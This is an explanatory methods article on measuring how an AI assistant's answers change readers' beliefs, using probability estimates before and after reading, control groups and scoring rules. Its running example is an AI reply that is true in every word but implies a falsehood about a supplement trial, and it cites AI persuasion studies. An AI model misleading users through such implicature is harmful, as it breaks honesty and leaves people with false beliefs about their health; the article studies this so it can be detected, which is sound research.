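# Measuring how AI answers change beliefs by asking for probabilities before and after

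## What the test measures

Researchers can measure how an AI system's answer changes its readers' beliefs by asking them how likely a claim is to be true before and after they read the answer. Other participants, chosen at random, make the same two estimates but read a different text or nothing in between. If the people who read the answer end up more convinced of the claim than those who didn't, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the answer caused the difference.

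The design draws on persuasion and advertising research, where researchers have long asked people what they believe after they see a message. It also uses ideas from the study of language, because readers infer more from a sentence than its words state. The hardest case for the method is an answer that is true in every word but still leaves people believing something false.

### Credence and the target claim

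A *credence* is the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that a person assigns to a claim being true. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 90 percent is nearly sure it will rain, and someone at 50 percent thinks rain and no rain equally likely. Asking for credences shows how much a belief changed, which a true-or-false question can't do. A reader who goes from 55 to 85 percent would answer "true" both times, while a reader who goes from 49 to 51 percent would switch from "false" to "true".

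The *target claim* is the statement in which the experimenters measure a reader's credence. They choose it before anyone takes part, and they need to know whether it is true so that they can tell if the reader's credence has become more or less accurate. Often they choose a false claim that the answer may suggest without stating.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether a supplement is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, and the assistant replies, "No interactions were reported in the manufacturer's trial." The reply is true, but nobody in the trial was taking blood pressure tablets, so it could not have found an interaction with them even if one exists. The target claim is "The trial included people taking blood pressure tablets," which is false but which a reader could easily believe after reading the reply.

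The user wants to know whether the supplement is safe with the tablets. That would make a poor target claim because nobody in the example knows the answer, so if readers grew more confident that the combination was safe, the experimenters could not call them mistaken. The list of who took part in the trial completely settles the narrower claim that the trial included patients like the user. However, this claim is further from the decision the reader has to make, since a person might believe it and still ask her doctor before taking the supplement.

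### What the words state and what readers infer

The *literal content* of an answer is what its words state. The reply in the example states only that the manufacturer ran a trial and that nobody reported an interaction in it. An *implicature* is what a reader infers from the speaker's choice to say this and not something else. In the example, the reader infers the claim about who took part in the trial, which the reply never states.

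The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by proposing that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which means saying what he believes to be true, giving as much information as the conversation needs, staying relevant and being clear. When a remark taken literally would fall short of that, listeners look for a further belief that would make it a sensible thing to say. The user in the example asked about blood pressure tablets. A trial that included nobody taking them would be irrelevant to the question, and a cooperative speaker who knew this would have mentioned it, so the reader concludes that the trial did include such people. The reader can draw this conclusion whether or not the assistant intended it, because she only has to treat the reply as she would treat one from a helpful person. The experiment can therefore leave open whether a language model means things in Grice's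 sense.

An implicature differs from literal content in that a speaker can take it back without self-contradiction. The assistant could have added "though I don't know who took part" and the reply would still have made sense, but adding "though several were reported" would have contradicted it. Linguists call this *cancellation*, and experimenters can use it to separate how much of a change in belief comes from the words and how much from the inference.

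Readers respond when a later remark cancels an implication. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) found this in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, where they collected human judgments to compare with those of AI models. In one of their examples, Bo asks Aya whether he can help, and she replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo infers that he should go and buy them. Aya then adds that Cai must have gotten around to it by now, which weakens the inference. The researchers gave 90 people batches drawn from 271 such items and had them rate the implied belief on a seven-point scale from "absolutely impossible" to "absolutely certain". Half the items in each batch included the cancelling remark. Raters tended to score items without the remark above their own average and items with it below.

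That is good evidence that people draw these inferences and drop them when given a reason. It does not show how much the original remark changed anyone's beliefs, because the raters gave no rating before reading it.

### Why checking each sentence is not enough

An answer can mislead without containing an error, so fact-checking can miss the problem. A fact-checker breaks the answer into separate statements, compares each with the evidence and counts the errors. The reply about the supplement contains only one statement, which is true, so it gets a perfect score. A more careful check would give the same result because the false claim is not in the text.

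The fact-checker could add the implied claims to the list, but she would then be predicting what other people infer, and different people may infer different things from the same reply. A pharmacist who knows that many trials exclude people on other medication may notice at once that the reply does not answer the question, while a worried patient may take it as a yes. The inference also depends on what the user asked. If he had asked whether the manufacturer had ever run a trial, the same sentence would have raised no expectation about blood pressure.

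Even trained judges disagree about such cases. Before turning to the public, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had two professional linguists judge whether each proposed implicature in the same batch of items was plausible. The linguists agreed 85 percent of the time, but much of this agreement was to be expected because the researchers had picked items that seemed to carry an implicature. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.34, which the researchers attribute to how lopsided the judgments were. Expert opinion is a reasonable way to choose a target claim, but a weak substitute for asking readers what they believe.

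AI developers have written rules about this kind of answer. In the constitution it publishes for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them never to try to create false impressions, and it lists "technically true statements", "selective emphasis" and "misleading implicature" among the forbidden means. OpenAI asks for honesty and transparency in its own rules, the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this in broader terms as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI also said its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

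A test on readers bears on such rules only indirectly, because Anthropic's wording concerns what a model tries to do, while the test measures how readers' beliefs change. An assistant that had seen only the summary of the trial might give the misleading reply in good faith, and its readers would be just as wrong as if it had meant to mislead them.

### The belief shift

Suppose the experimenters show the reply to a few hundred people, and 80 percent of them then think the trial included people on blood pressure tablets. The reply may not be the cause. Perhaps 80 percent would have thought so anyway, because they assume that manufacturers test supplements on the sort of people who buy them. Similarly, in *Identifying Misleading Advertising*, Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981) found that 82 percent of people who saw an advertisement for granola bars greatly overrated the bars' nutritional value,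 as did 87 percent of those who had not seen it.

A low level of false belief after reading an answer also doesn't show that the answer was harmless. If one reader in ten believes a dangerous falsehood after reading it, and only one in a hundred would have believed it otherwise, the answer has done damage.

What the experimenters want, then, is a difference. The *belief shift* is the change in credence that the answer causes:

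*belief shift = average credence after reading the answer − average credence the same people would have reported at that moment without reading it*

The second term is hypothetical for everyone who read the answer. The example below illustrates the definition with invented figures for four people, as if we could know both numbers for each.

| Participant | Credence with the answer | Credence without it | Difference |
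|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 85 | 45 | +40 |
| Ben | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Carla | 70 | 30 | +40 |
| David, a pharmacist | 5 | 25 | −20 |
| Average | 55 | 40 | +15 |

The belief shift is 15 percentage points. Since the target claim is false, a positive shift means the answer pushed people toward error. People who read the answer gave the claim an average probability of 55 percent, but most of that belief is what they would have held without reading it.

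Nobody in the table changed their probability by 15 points. Anna and Carla changed theirs a lot, Ben ignored the reply, and David took its evasiveness as a sign that the trial had left such patients out. An average shift near zero could therefore come from an answer that everyone ignored, or from one that misled half its readers and made the other half suspicious.

Real experimenters never see the whole table, because Anna either reads the reply or does not, so one of her two numbers is always missing. Random assignment lets them estimate the average effect of the reply, though not its effect on any individual. If chance alone decides who reads the reply, the people who do not read it resemble, on average, the people who do. Their average credence is therefore an estimate of what the readers' average would have been without the reply. With four participants the resemblance would be too poor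 to rely on, but it improves as the groups grow.

The first estimate, which records what each person thought before reading the answer, helps but may differ from what they would have said at the second question without it. Suppose the four people averaged 35 percent at the start and 55 percent after reading the answer. Without the answer, they would have drifted up to 40 percent by the second question, perhaps because they had thought a little longer about how companies run trials. Subtracting before from after gives 20 points, but 5 of those have nothing to do with the answer.

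Some related work uses a looser definition than this one. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' formal condition for an implicature requires only that the implied belief be more probable than its negation after the remark. A belief that everyone already held at 70 percent would meet that condition even if the remark had no effect. This does little harm in a study of which inferences people recognize, but using it to measure how an answer changes its readers' beliefs would repeat the mistake about the granola bars.

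### One session from start to finish

A participant first reads a short description of a situation in which a company has run a trial of a supplement it sells, and someone has asked an AI assistant whether the supplement is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. She then estimates, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely it is that the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets. Her estimate of 40 percent is the *baseline*, the credence she reports before reading the assistant's answer.

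The description has to mention the trial, or the question would make no sense, but it can't mention "healthy volunteers", because that would reveal the answer. The baseline question may also prompt people to check the reply for whether the trial included such patients and notice that the information is missing. Ordinary users would have no particular reason to check.

Next, participants randomly assigned to see the AI's answer read it. The experimenters save the text beforehand so that everyone in this group reads the same words, because an AI system may well word its reply differently if it receives the same question twice. Participants in a *control condition*, a randomly assigned comparison group, see no answer at this point, an unrelated text, or an altered answer.

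For the second estimate, the experimenters repeat the baseline question exactly, on the same scale. Our participant now answers 70, a rise of 30 points. For the reasons above, the experimenters measure the belief shift by comparing her group's average with the control group's, not by her rise alone.

Check questions must come after the second estimate because they would draw the reader's attention to what the reply left out. Some test whether she read the text at all, for example by asking what the trial reported. Another might ask whether the answer stated that people on blood pressure tablets took part. If she says yes, she is misremembering her own inference as something she read. If she says no but still gives an estimate of 70 percent, she knows that she drew the conclusion herself.

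Excluding participants who fail a question about the AI's answer would make the two groups differ. Participants who saw no answer cannot fail the question, so the exclusion would remove careless people only from the group that saw one.

The session ends with a debriefing. The researchers tell the participant what they were studying, that the supplement does not exist, that the trial in the story included nobody taking blood pressure tablets, and that they chose the reply because it was both true and potentially misleading. They wait until she has given all her estimates, because this information would spoil any estimate made afterward. Debriefing matters much more when the product is real, because the researchers have knowingly risked leaving her with a false belief about a medicine. They owe her the correct information before she leaves.

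## How to ask for a probability

The participant in the session above saw the same question twice: "How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets?" The question's wording and the scale beneath it affect the answers, and a poor choice of either can hide a real change in belief or make it look smaller than it is.

### Probability, agreement and confidence

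Surveys often ask how far people agree with a statement. For a factual claim, the answer is ambiguous, because someone who reports 70 percent agreement may mean that the claim is probably true, that most of it is true, or that she approves of it. Asking "How confident are you?" is worse. If two people are sure that a claim is false, one may answer 5 because she has little confidence in the claim, while the other may answer 95 because she is very confident in her own opinion. Asking for the probability that the claim is true avoids both problems.

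*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of question. For factual claims, participants moved a slider from 0 ("certainly false") to 100 ("certainly true"). For opinions, which have no agreed truth, the slider ran from complete disagreement to complete agreement. This split is sensible, but ten points of agreement and ten points of probability are different quantities.

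A verbal scale, such as the seven-point one that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues gave their raters, is easier to use but coarse. Seven evenly spaced steps would lie almost 17 points apart on a 0–100 scale. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI. The average changes in their first experiment were between 12 and 14 points, which is large for a single conversation but less than one step of the verbal scale.

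People can give useful probabilities, at least about their own lives. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reviews surveys in which older Americans' average estimates of their chances of survival were close to those in official life tables, and teenagers' estimates of their chances of finishing high school predicted whether they did. It is harder to show that people accurately report their beliefs about something like a supplement trial. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can observe a belief directly, so researchers often judge a method by how well the reported beliefs predict what people do.

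### Slider or typed number

Bruine de Bruin and Carman randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to one of three ways of estimating the chances of events such as catching flu or dying within ten years. Participants typed a number, clicked on a line running from 0 to 100, or clicked on a line that then magnified the area around the click. The numbers 0, 50 and 100 made up 31 percent of the typed answers and 5 percent of the answers on either line.

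Some of that difference arose because the lines recorded answers to two decimals, so a person aiming for 50 could easily land on 50.31. Even after the researchers rounded every answer to a whole number, the three favorites made up 32 percent of typed answers, compared with 15 percent on the plain line and 20 percent on the magnifying one. Answers given on the lines matched people's age, health and behavior at least as well as typed answers did, so the extra variety was not just noise. Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend the plain line.

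In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, the economist Paul Healy gives the opposite advice, telling researchers to have participants type a number. Many of his experiments use problems with an exact answer, such as the chance of drawing a red marble when 12 of 20 are red, so a click that lands on 58 instead of 60 counts as a mistake. Few people have such an exact opinion about who took part in a supplement trial. Random slips of a point or two will average out over a few hundred people, but a large number of 50s from people who had no idea what to answer will not. The plain line, with the selected number displayed beside it, is therefore better for measuring a belief shift.

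The line should show no marker until the participant clicks, because a slider's starting position can bias answers toward it. It also needs to be labeled "certainly false" at 0, "equally likely to be true or false" at 50, and "certainly true" at 100. Experimenters who want everyone to take a side can make 50 unavailable, as Wu and colleagues did, but then participants who think the odds are even must report something they don't believe. All groups must use the same format for both estimates, because the effect of a different format could be mistaken for a change in belief.

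### The two meanings of 50

A person who answers 50 may think the two possibilities are equally likely, or may mean "fifty-fifty" as people use it in conversation, to say they have no idea. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and found far more 50s than they would expect from the other answers. The excess vanished when they replaced the blank space for writing in a number with a scale that showed the possible answers. They concluded that the blank space had led some people to write 50 as a figure of speech.

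Those 50s can distort the measured belief shift even in an otherwise sound experiment. Suppose that everyone in the control condition would, if pressed, give the target claim 20 percent. Half of them have never thought about it and type 50 instead, so the group averages 35. The people who read the AI's answer have a basis for an estimate, and they average 60. The experimenters report a shift of 25 points, but they would have found 40 with a better question.

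A follow-up question can separate the two meanings. Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked half of their Dutch participants to explain some of their numbers by choosing among four statements. Two described the number as a relatively good estimate, the third was that the participant had "no idea about the chances", and the fourth was that no one can know the chances. The pair had used a similar question in *Measuring risk perceptions* (2011) to test their suspicion that 50 often means not knowing. People who had answered 50 were more likely than others to choose "no idea" or "no one can know". People who chose those explanations also gave probabilities that fitted their own circumstances less well. For example, their answers about dying matched their state of health less closely.

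In an experiment on AI answers, the follow-up should come after the second estimate, because asking people to justify a baseline would make them think harder about the claim than a user would. It is safer to keep everyone in the main comparison, including people who had no idea, and report how many 50s of each kind there were. An answer may have its largest effect on people who had no idea. If reading it gives some of them an idea, excluding those who still have none would remove more people from the control condition than from the group that read the answer.

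### Rounding to tens and fives

Most people also round their answers. In *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) studied 2002 to 2014 answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. About half of the respondents rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and about one in twenty did the reverse. Respondents used 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5. Each person's rounding habits stayed much the same from one survey to the next.

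Rounding makes an individual's change hard to interpret, but it distorts an average less. If ten people have credences of 40, 41, 42 and so on up to 49, and each rounds to the nearest ten, five report 40 and five report 50, for an average of 45. If an answer then raises each person's credence by 3 points, the three who were at 42, 43 and 44 now report 50 instead of 40, and the other seven report the same number as before. The average report rises to 48, which matches the true change of 3 points even though each person reported a change of either 0 or 10.

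This works because the ten credences were evenly spread. If all ten people had started at exactly 40, a rise of 3 points would have left every report at 40, hiding the shift. The problem is worst with people who use only 0, 50 and 100, because their credence can change by 20 points or more without changing the number they report.

A single answer does not show how coarsely someone rounds. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari therefore proposed in 2010 to infer this from all of a person's answers, an approach that Gouret (2016) discusses in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*. If someone has answered a long series of questions with only 0, 50 and 100, her 50 may stand for anything between about 25 and 75. If she has used 38 and 62 elsewhere, her 50 probably means something close to 50. Experimenters who use such ranges also get a range for the belief shift. This is less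 convenient than a single figure, but it shows how much the result depends on taking round numbers literally.

### Why a squared penalty rewards honesty

Participants might answer carelessly, or give the number they think makes them look smartest. Economists try to prevent this by paying for accuracy. They use a formula called a *scoring rule*, which sets the payment based on the reported probability and whether the claim is true. Under a good rule, a person expects to earn the most by reporting the probability she actually believes.

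The best-known rule subtracts a squared error. Let *p* be the participant's credence and *r* the number she reports, both written as fractions, so that 70 percent is 0.7. If the claim turns out to be true, she loses (1 − *r*)², and if it is false she loses *r*². She thinks the claim is true with probability *p*, so the loss she expects is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p* − 2*pr* + *r*²

= (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

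She can't affect *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on what she believes. The other part, (*r* − *p*)², is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes.

The squaring is essential because without it, a participant who understood the rule would claim to be certain. Suppose the loss were the distance between the report and the truth, and her credence were 0.7. Her average loss would be 0.42 if she reported 0.7 but only 0.30 if she reported 1, because she would lose nothing in the 70 percent of cases where the claim is true.

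The calculation assumes that she cares only about her average payment. Many people will accept a slightly lower average payment to avoid a bad outcome. Under the squared rule, they can do this by reporting closer to 50 percent, because a report of 50 percent pays the same whether the claim is true or false. A cautious person with a credence of 80 percent might therefore report 65 percent.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) removes this temptation, in theory, by using the penalty to set the *chance* of winning a fixed prize. A participant who reports *r* wins with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the claim is true and 1 − *r*² if it is false. Because she either gets the prize or doesn't, she should prefer a larger chance of getting it, however cautious she is. Her best report is therefore again her credence. For someone whose credence is 80 percent, the chances of winning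 are as follows.

| Report | Chance of the prize if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 90 | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 80 | 96 | 36 | 84 |
| 70 | 91 | 51 | 83 |
| 60 | 84 | 64 | 80 |
| 50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

### What participants do when they see the odds

The table also shows the rule's weakness. Reporting 70 instead of 80 lowers the overall chance of the prize by one percentage point, but raises the chance if the claim is false from 36 to 51 percent. People who don't combine the two columns, or who dislike a low chance in either, may prefer to report 70.

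Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report probabilities truthfully when they are rewarded for doing so. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance, such as 2 in 10, that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, and then asked them for that chance. The correct answer was on the screen, so the researchers could count any other answer as a false report. All the students heard that accurate reporting gave them the best chance of winning an $8 prize. One group of 60 also saw the exact odds of winning with each possible report, and another group of 60 did not.

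The students who saw the odds gave false reports 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for those who did not. When the correct answer was not 50, the rates were 52.8 and 20.3 percent. More than half of the false reports in the group that saw the odds lay between the correct answer and 50. One student explained afterward that staying at 50–50 gave a 75 percent chance of winning the money whichever urn the computer chose. Another group learned the odds gradually from the results of each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

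A pull toward 50 shrinks differences between groups. If every report lies a fifth of the way from the person's credence to 50, true averages of 40 and 55 become 42 and 54, and a belief shift of 15 points looks like 12. Danz and colleagues found a similar narrowing when they repeated a well-known study of how confident men and women are of winning a contest. Without the odds on display, men put their chance of coming first about 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the odds on display, the gap was 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

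More recent experiments suggest that the problem depends on how researchers present the task. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull toward the center. But Healy and Kagel found little of it in their own experiments, which Healy (2026) describes in *ExpEcon Methods*. On a question whose answer was 60 percent, 96.6 percent of people who saw the binarized rule's odds answered correctly, compared with 92.1 percent of people who saw no payment details. On a question whose answer was 50 percent, the figures were 84.8 percent and 93.7 percent, respectively.

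Healy and Kagel also had participants work in pairs and agree on a number by text chat, so that the researchers could read any plans to misreport. Under the binarized rule, only one pair reported a number different from the one they had said they believed. Healy suspects that the Pittsburgh slider contributed to the earlier result, since students who clicked close to the right place but missed it would have counted as misreporting. Imprecise clicking can explain at most part of that result, because students who weren't shown the odds used the same slider and made half as many false reports. The odds on the Pittsburgh screen changed with every movement of the slider, though, which may have made them unusually distracting.

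Healy prefers to pay participants through a list of choices instead. In each row, the participant chooses between getting the prize if the claim is true and getting it with a stated chance, which rises from 1 to 100 percent down the list. She types the chance at which she would switch from the first option to the second, and a computer picks one row and gives her the option she chose there. If her credence is 70 percent, she has no reason to type 50, because if the computer picked the 60 percent row, she would get a 60 percent chance at the prize instead of a bet she thinks she has a 70 percent chance of winning. She can see this by considering one row at a time, without averaging anything.

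For either rule, Healy advises researchers to explain the payment in the opening instructions and leave it off the screen where people answer. Danz and colleagues' results support this, since a short description in words, without the odds, produced false reports only 24.5 percent of the time. Paying nothing for accuracy may also be reasonable. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* compared several methods with simply asking and, according to the summary in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, argues that simply asking may be cheaper and at least as accurate in online research.

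The case for simply asking, without paying for accuracy, is even stronger when participants are judging an AI's answer. A bonus for accuracy gives them a reason to search the answer for gaps or look up the truth, which ordinary users don't have. Participants will read more as they normally would if they are paid a flat fee and asked for an honest estimate. If the experimenters do pay for accuracy, they should pay for only one of the two estimates, chosen at random, so that participants can't use one estimate to hedge against the other.

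### Claims with no settled answer

All these payment rules require someone to establish whether the claim is true. Experimenters can often replace an unsettled claim with a narrower one that can be checked, as in the supplement example. If no suitable narrower claim exists, they can still ask for probabilities without paying for accuracy. This lets them measure how much an answer changed readers' probabilities, but not whether the change brought readers closer to the truth.

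Economists have also found a way to reward honesty without knowing the truth. In the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, each participant picks an answer and predicts what share of the others will pick each answer. Under the scoring in Healy's lecture, participants earn the logarithm of the ratio of their answer's actual share to its average predicted share, and they lose points for inaccurate predictions. If 30 percent of people pick an answer and the average prediction was 20 percent, everyone who picked it earns log(30/20), or about 0.41. If the figures were reversed, they would lose the same amount.

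The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do. Each participant therefore expects the others to underestimate how common her opinion is, which would give it a positive score. The proof requires a large number of participants, and answering honestly is the best strategy only for someone who expects the others to answer honestly too. The method also needs a fixed menu of answers, so probabilities would have to be grouped into bands such as 60 to 80 percent. Few participants will follow the reasoning, and people had trouble with a much simpler rule, so an unpaid question is usually the better choice.

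### Wording the target claim

A target claim must be specific enough for a record to settle it. "The trial was thorough" is too vague, because two people could read the full record and still disagree. "The trial included people taking blood pressure tablets" works if the trial in the story included none. If it had included one such patient among 400, the claim would be true but misleading. The claim should also make only one assertion. Someone who gives 30 percent to "The trial included people taking blood pressure tablets and found no interaction" might doubt either half.

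The claim must not repeat the answer's words. In the example, the assistant said, "No interactions were reported in the manufacturer's trial." Suppose the target claim were "The manufacturer's trial reported no interactions with blood pressure tablets." This is true because the trial included no patients taking those tablets, so there were no such interactions to report. A careful reader who noticed that gap and a reader who was completely misled could therefore both give the claim 100 percent. Even when repeating the words would make a false claim, people may rate it as likely merely because they recognize the wording. The experimenters need to state the belief they suspect readers of forming in new words, but the claim should not require a second inference, as "The supplement is safe" would.

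Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Survey researchers can detect this by reversing a question for half of the participants. Bruine de Bruin and Carman, for example, asked some people for their chance of dying within ten years and others for their chance of living. For the supplement, the reversed claim would be "Nobody in the trial was taking blood pressure tablets", and the experimenters would subtract each answer to it from 100. This reversal is risky because it states what the assistant left out. A small pilot study would show whether it changes the results.

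The target claim should appear among *decoy claims*, other statements about the same story that participants rate in the same way. Decoys for the supplement story might include "The trial lasted at least six months" and "The trial took place at more than one hospital." Decoys make it harder for participants to guess which claim the experimenters care about. They also give the experimenters the series of answers they need to judge how each person rounds.

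Decoys also help to explain why estimates shift. The assistant's reply gives no information about hospitals, so if readers become more confident that the trial took place at several of them, the reply has probably improved their opinion of the trial in general. If they become more confident only in the claim about blood pressure tablets, they more likely drew a specific inference from the reply. Five or six claims in random order should be enough, since a longer list would tire people and make their second estimates careless.

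### Is it true, did the AI say it, did the AI mean it?

A reader can believe a claim that the AI never stated, and she can also see what a reply is suggesting without believing it. Three separate questions keep these apart. For the supplement they are:

- **Is it true?** "How likely is it that the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets?" (0 = certainly false, 100 = certainly true)
- **Did the AI say it?** "Did the assistant's reply state that the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets?" (yes or no)
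- **Did the AI mean it?** "Suppose a helpful person had written this reply. Would that person have wanted the user to conclude that the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets?" (yes or no)

Only the question about truth measures credence, so only its answers are used to calculate the belief shift. The question about meaning mentions a helpful person because some participants will think a computer program can't want anything, and would answer no for that reason alone.

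The combination of answers suggests how each reader arrived at her belief.

| Credence in the claim | Did the AI say it? | Did the AI mean it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | Yes | She drew the inference and believed it |
| High | Yes | Yes | She remembers her inference as something she read |
| Low | No | Yes | She noticed the suggestion and rejected it |
| High | No | No | She believes the claim for another reason, such as how she thinks companies run trials |

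Wu and colleagues' experiment shows why it is worth asking readers what they took from an answer. After each AI response, the researchers asked participants which side they thought the AI had taken. Participants moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, and in many of these cases they had misread which side it was on. Without that question, these shifts could have been mistaken for distrust.

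Like other check questions, the questions about meaning and about what the reply stated come after the second estimate, with the one about what the reply stated last. That question tests how carefully participants read if the reply is still on the screen, since they can look up the answer, and what they remember if it is gone. Testing memory is closer to the situation of a user who closed the chat an hour ago and is now deciding whether to take the supplement.

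## Control conditions

If researchers test only one group, the change between its two estimates includes any drift that would have happened without the AI's answer. The way researchers select participants can also produce a change, sometimes one large enough to be mistaken for persuasion.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI's answer can talk people out of a mistaken belief, so they pick people who report a high credence in it. The average credence in the wider population is 50. When people there report their credence twice with nothing in between, the two reports have a correlation of 0.7. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the second report followed exactly from the first, and 0 that the first was no guide to the second.) If the average and the spread of the reports are the same both times, the best prediction of a person's second report is

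*average + correlation × (first report − average)*

= 50 + 0.7 × (85 − 50) = 74.5

People who first say 85 will therefore say 74.5 on average the second time, without reading anything in between. If they had read an AI's answer, the researchers might have wrongly attributed the 10.5-point drop to the answer.

This happens because a report reflects both a lasting opinion and passing influences, such as a hasty click or a misread question. With a correlation of 0.7, lasting opinions account for 70 percent of the variation between people's reports and passing influences for the other 30 percent. Some people who report 85 are that sure, but others have a milder opinion and happened to report a high number. They outnumber the people who are surer and happened to report a low number, because milder opinions are more common. On average, 10.5 points of the group's 35-point distance from the population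 average, or 30 percent, are temporary. Statisticians call the resulting drop *regression to the mean*.

Regression also pulls low reports up. Experimenters testing the reply about the supplement might recruit only people with a baseline of 20, to leave room for a rise. With the same average and correlation, those people would say 29 the second time even if they read nothing. Since the target claim is false, a harmless reply would appear to mislead them by 9 points.

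Across the whole population, the rises and falls cancel out and the average stays at 50. The problem returns if researchers test everyone but split the results by baseline, because an answer that had no effect would then seem to have raised the doubters' probabilities and lowered the believers'.

A control group corrects for regression to the mean if the researchers select participants first and assign them to groups afterward. Both groups then regress by the same amount on average, so subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's removes the regression.

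This problem could have affected the results in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which reports two experiments where an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant had named. Both experiments kept only people who gave their theory a probability of at least 50 percent. In the first, everyone talked to the AI about their theory. Among people who had the standard conversation, average belief fell 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. That is close to the 10.5-point drop in the example above, where nobody read anything.

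Another group in the same experiment talked to an AI instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning, and their belief fell by only 3.8 points. This suggested that regression explained little of the larger drop. The second experiment confirmed this by having some participants talk to the AI about an unrelated topic. Their belief fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 points for people who had the standard conversation. Regression was probably small because participants gave their two ratings within the same session, about a theory they had chosen themselves.

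### What the control group sees

Any randomly assigned control group accounts for regression to the mean, but the meaning of the difference between the groups depends on what researchers show the control group.

| The control group sees | What researchers learn from the difference |
|---|---|
| No answer | What reading the answer added to people's existing beliefs |
| An unrelated AI text or conversation | What the answer's content did, apart from the time spent reading or chatting |
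| A plain list of facts | What the AI's explanation added to the facts |
| An encyclopedia text | Whether people would have been better informed by looking it up |
| A corrected version of the answer | How much false belief a better answer would have prevented |
| An answer pointing the other way | How far apart two answers can push similar people |

Showing the control group nothing comes closest to the definition of the belief shift, but it leaves less time between the two questions. A person who estimates the chance that the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets, and sees the same question ten seconds later, will probably repeat her number. People who read an answer in between have more time to reconsider or forget their first estimate, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the delay.

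Between the two probability questions, control participants read a text whose subject has no bearing on the target claim. Such a subject can be hard to choose. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues had control participants talk about firefighters, cats and dogs, or their experiences with the American medical system, so that the result would not depend on a single arbitrary choice of topic. The medical topic would be a poor control for the supplement experiment, because a person who had just complained about her insurer might trust medical companies less when she returned to the question about the trial.

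### Unrelated conversations in persuasion research

The largest experiments on AI persuasion use unrelated conversations as their main control. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues, in three studies with 76,977 British participants. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers defined the persuasive effect as the difference between the treatment and control groups' average ratings afterward, and used the initial ratings only to make that comparison more precise.

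In the first study, the researchers assigned 20 percent of participants to the control condition. Four-fifths of those had a nonpolitical conversation with an AI, and the rest read a nonpolitical text. In each of the later studies, the control group was only 5 percent of participants, and everyone in it had a conversation. The topics were dogs, cats, working in an office, working at home, digital books, printed books, iPhones and Android phones. A small control group was enough partly because the studies were so large that 5 percent was still more than 1,000 people. It also helped that many of the researchers' questions were about differences between models or methods of persuasion, which they could answer by comparing the treatment groups directly.

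Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of control in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI systems with human persuaders. Control participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. People who talked to elite competitive debaters ended up 8.3 points closer to the position the debater argued for than the control group did. Some of that difference may come from talking to a person instead of a machine. This does not affect the study's main result, that AI systems were 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, because that comparison in effect subtracts the same control average from both sides.

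Fewer people can also quit the control condition because it is much easier than the treatment. In the first study of *The levers of political persuasion*, 3.1 percent of the control group left without giving a second report, compared with 10.6 percent of the people who talked to the smallest model. If those who leave are the ones the AI irritated, the AI will look more persuasive than it was. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this by assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their main results barely changed.

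### A list of facts

A control group that has an unrelated conversation cannot show whether people needed the AI, because a page of facts might have changed their minds just as well. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) included both an unrelated conversation and a page of facts as controls. One experiment ran soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the other soon after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The main analyses covered the participants who held a conspiratorial view of the event, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second.

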